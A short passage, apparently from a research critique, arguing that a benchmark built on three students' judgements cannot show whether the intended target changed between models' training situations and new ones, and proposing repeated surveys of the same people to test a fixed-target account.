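Three students cannot represent all users, and each may have a settled view even where they disagree. The benchmark doesn't record what people wanted in the models' training situations, so it cannot show whether the target changed. To test that, researchers would need to ask the same people about both familiar and new situations, more than once. The fixed-target account would be supported if people consistently agreed with each other in both kinds of situation and their answers followed the same rule.
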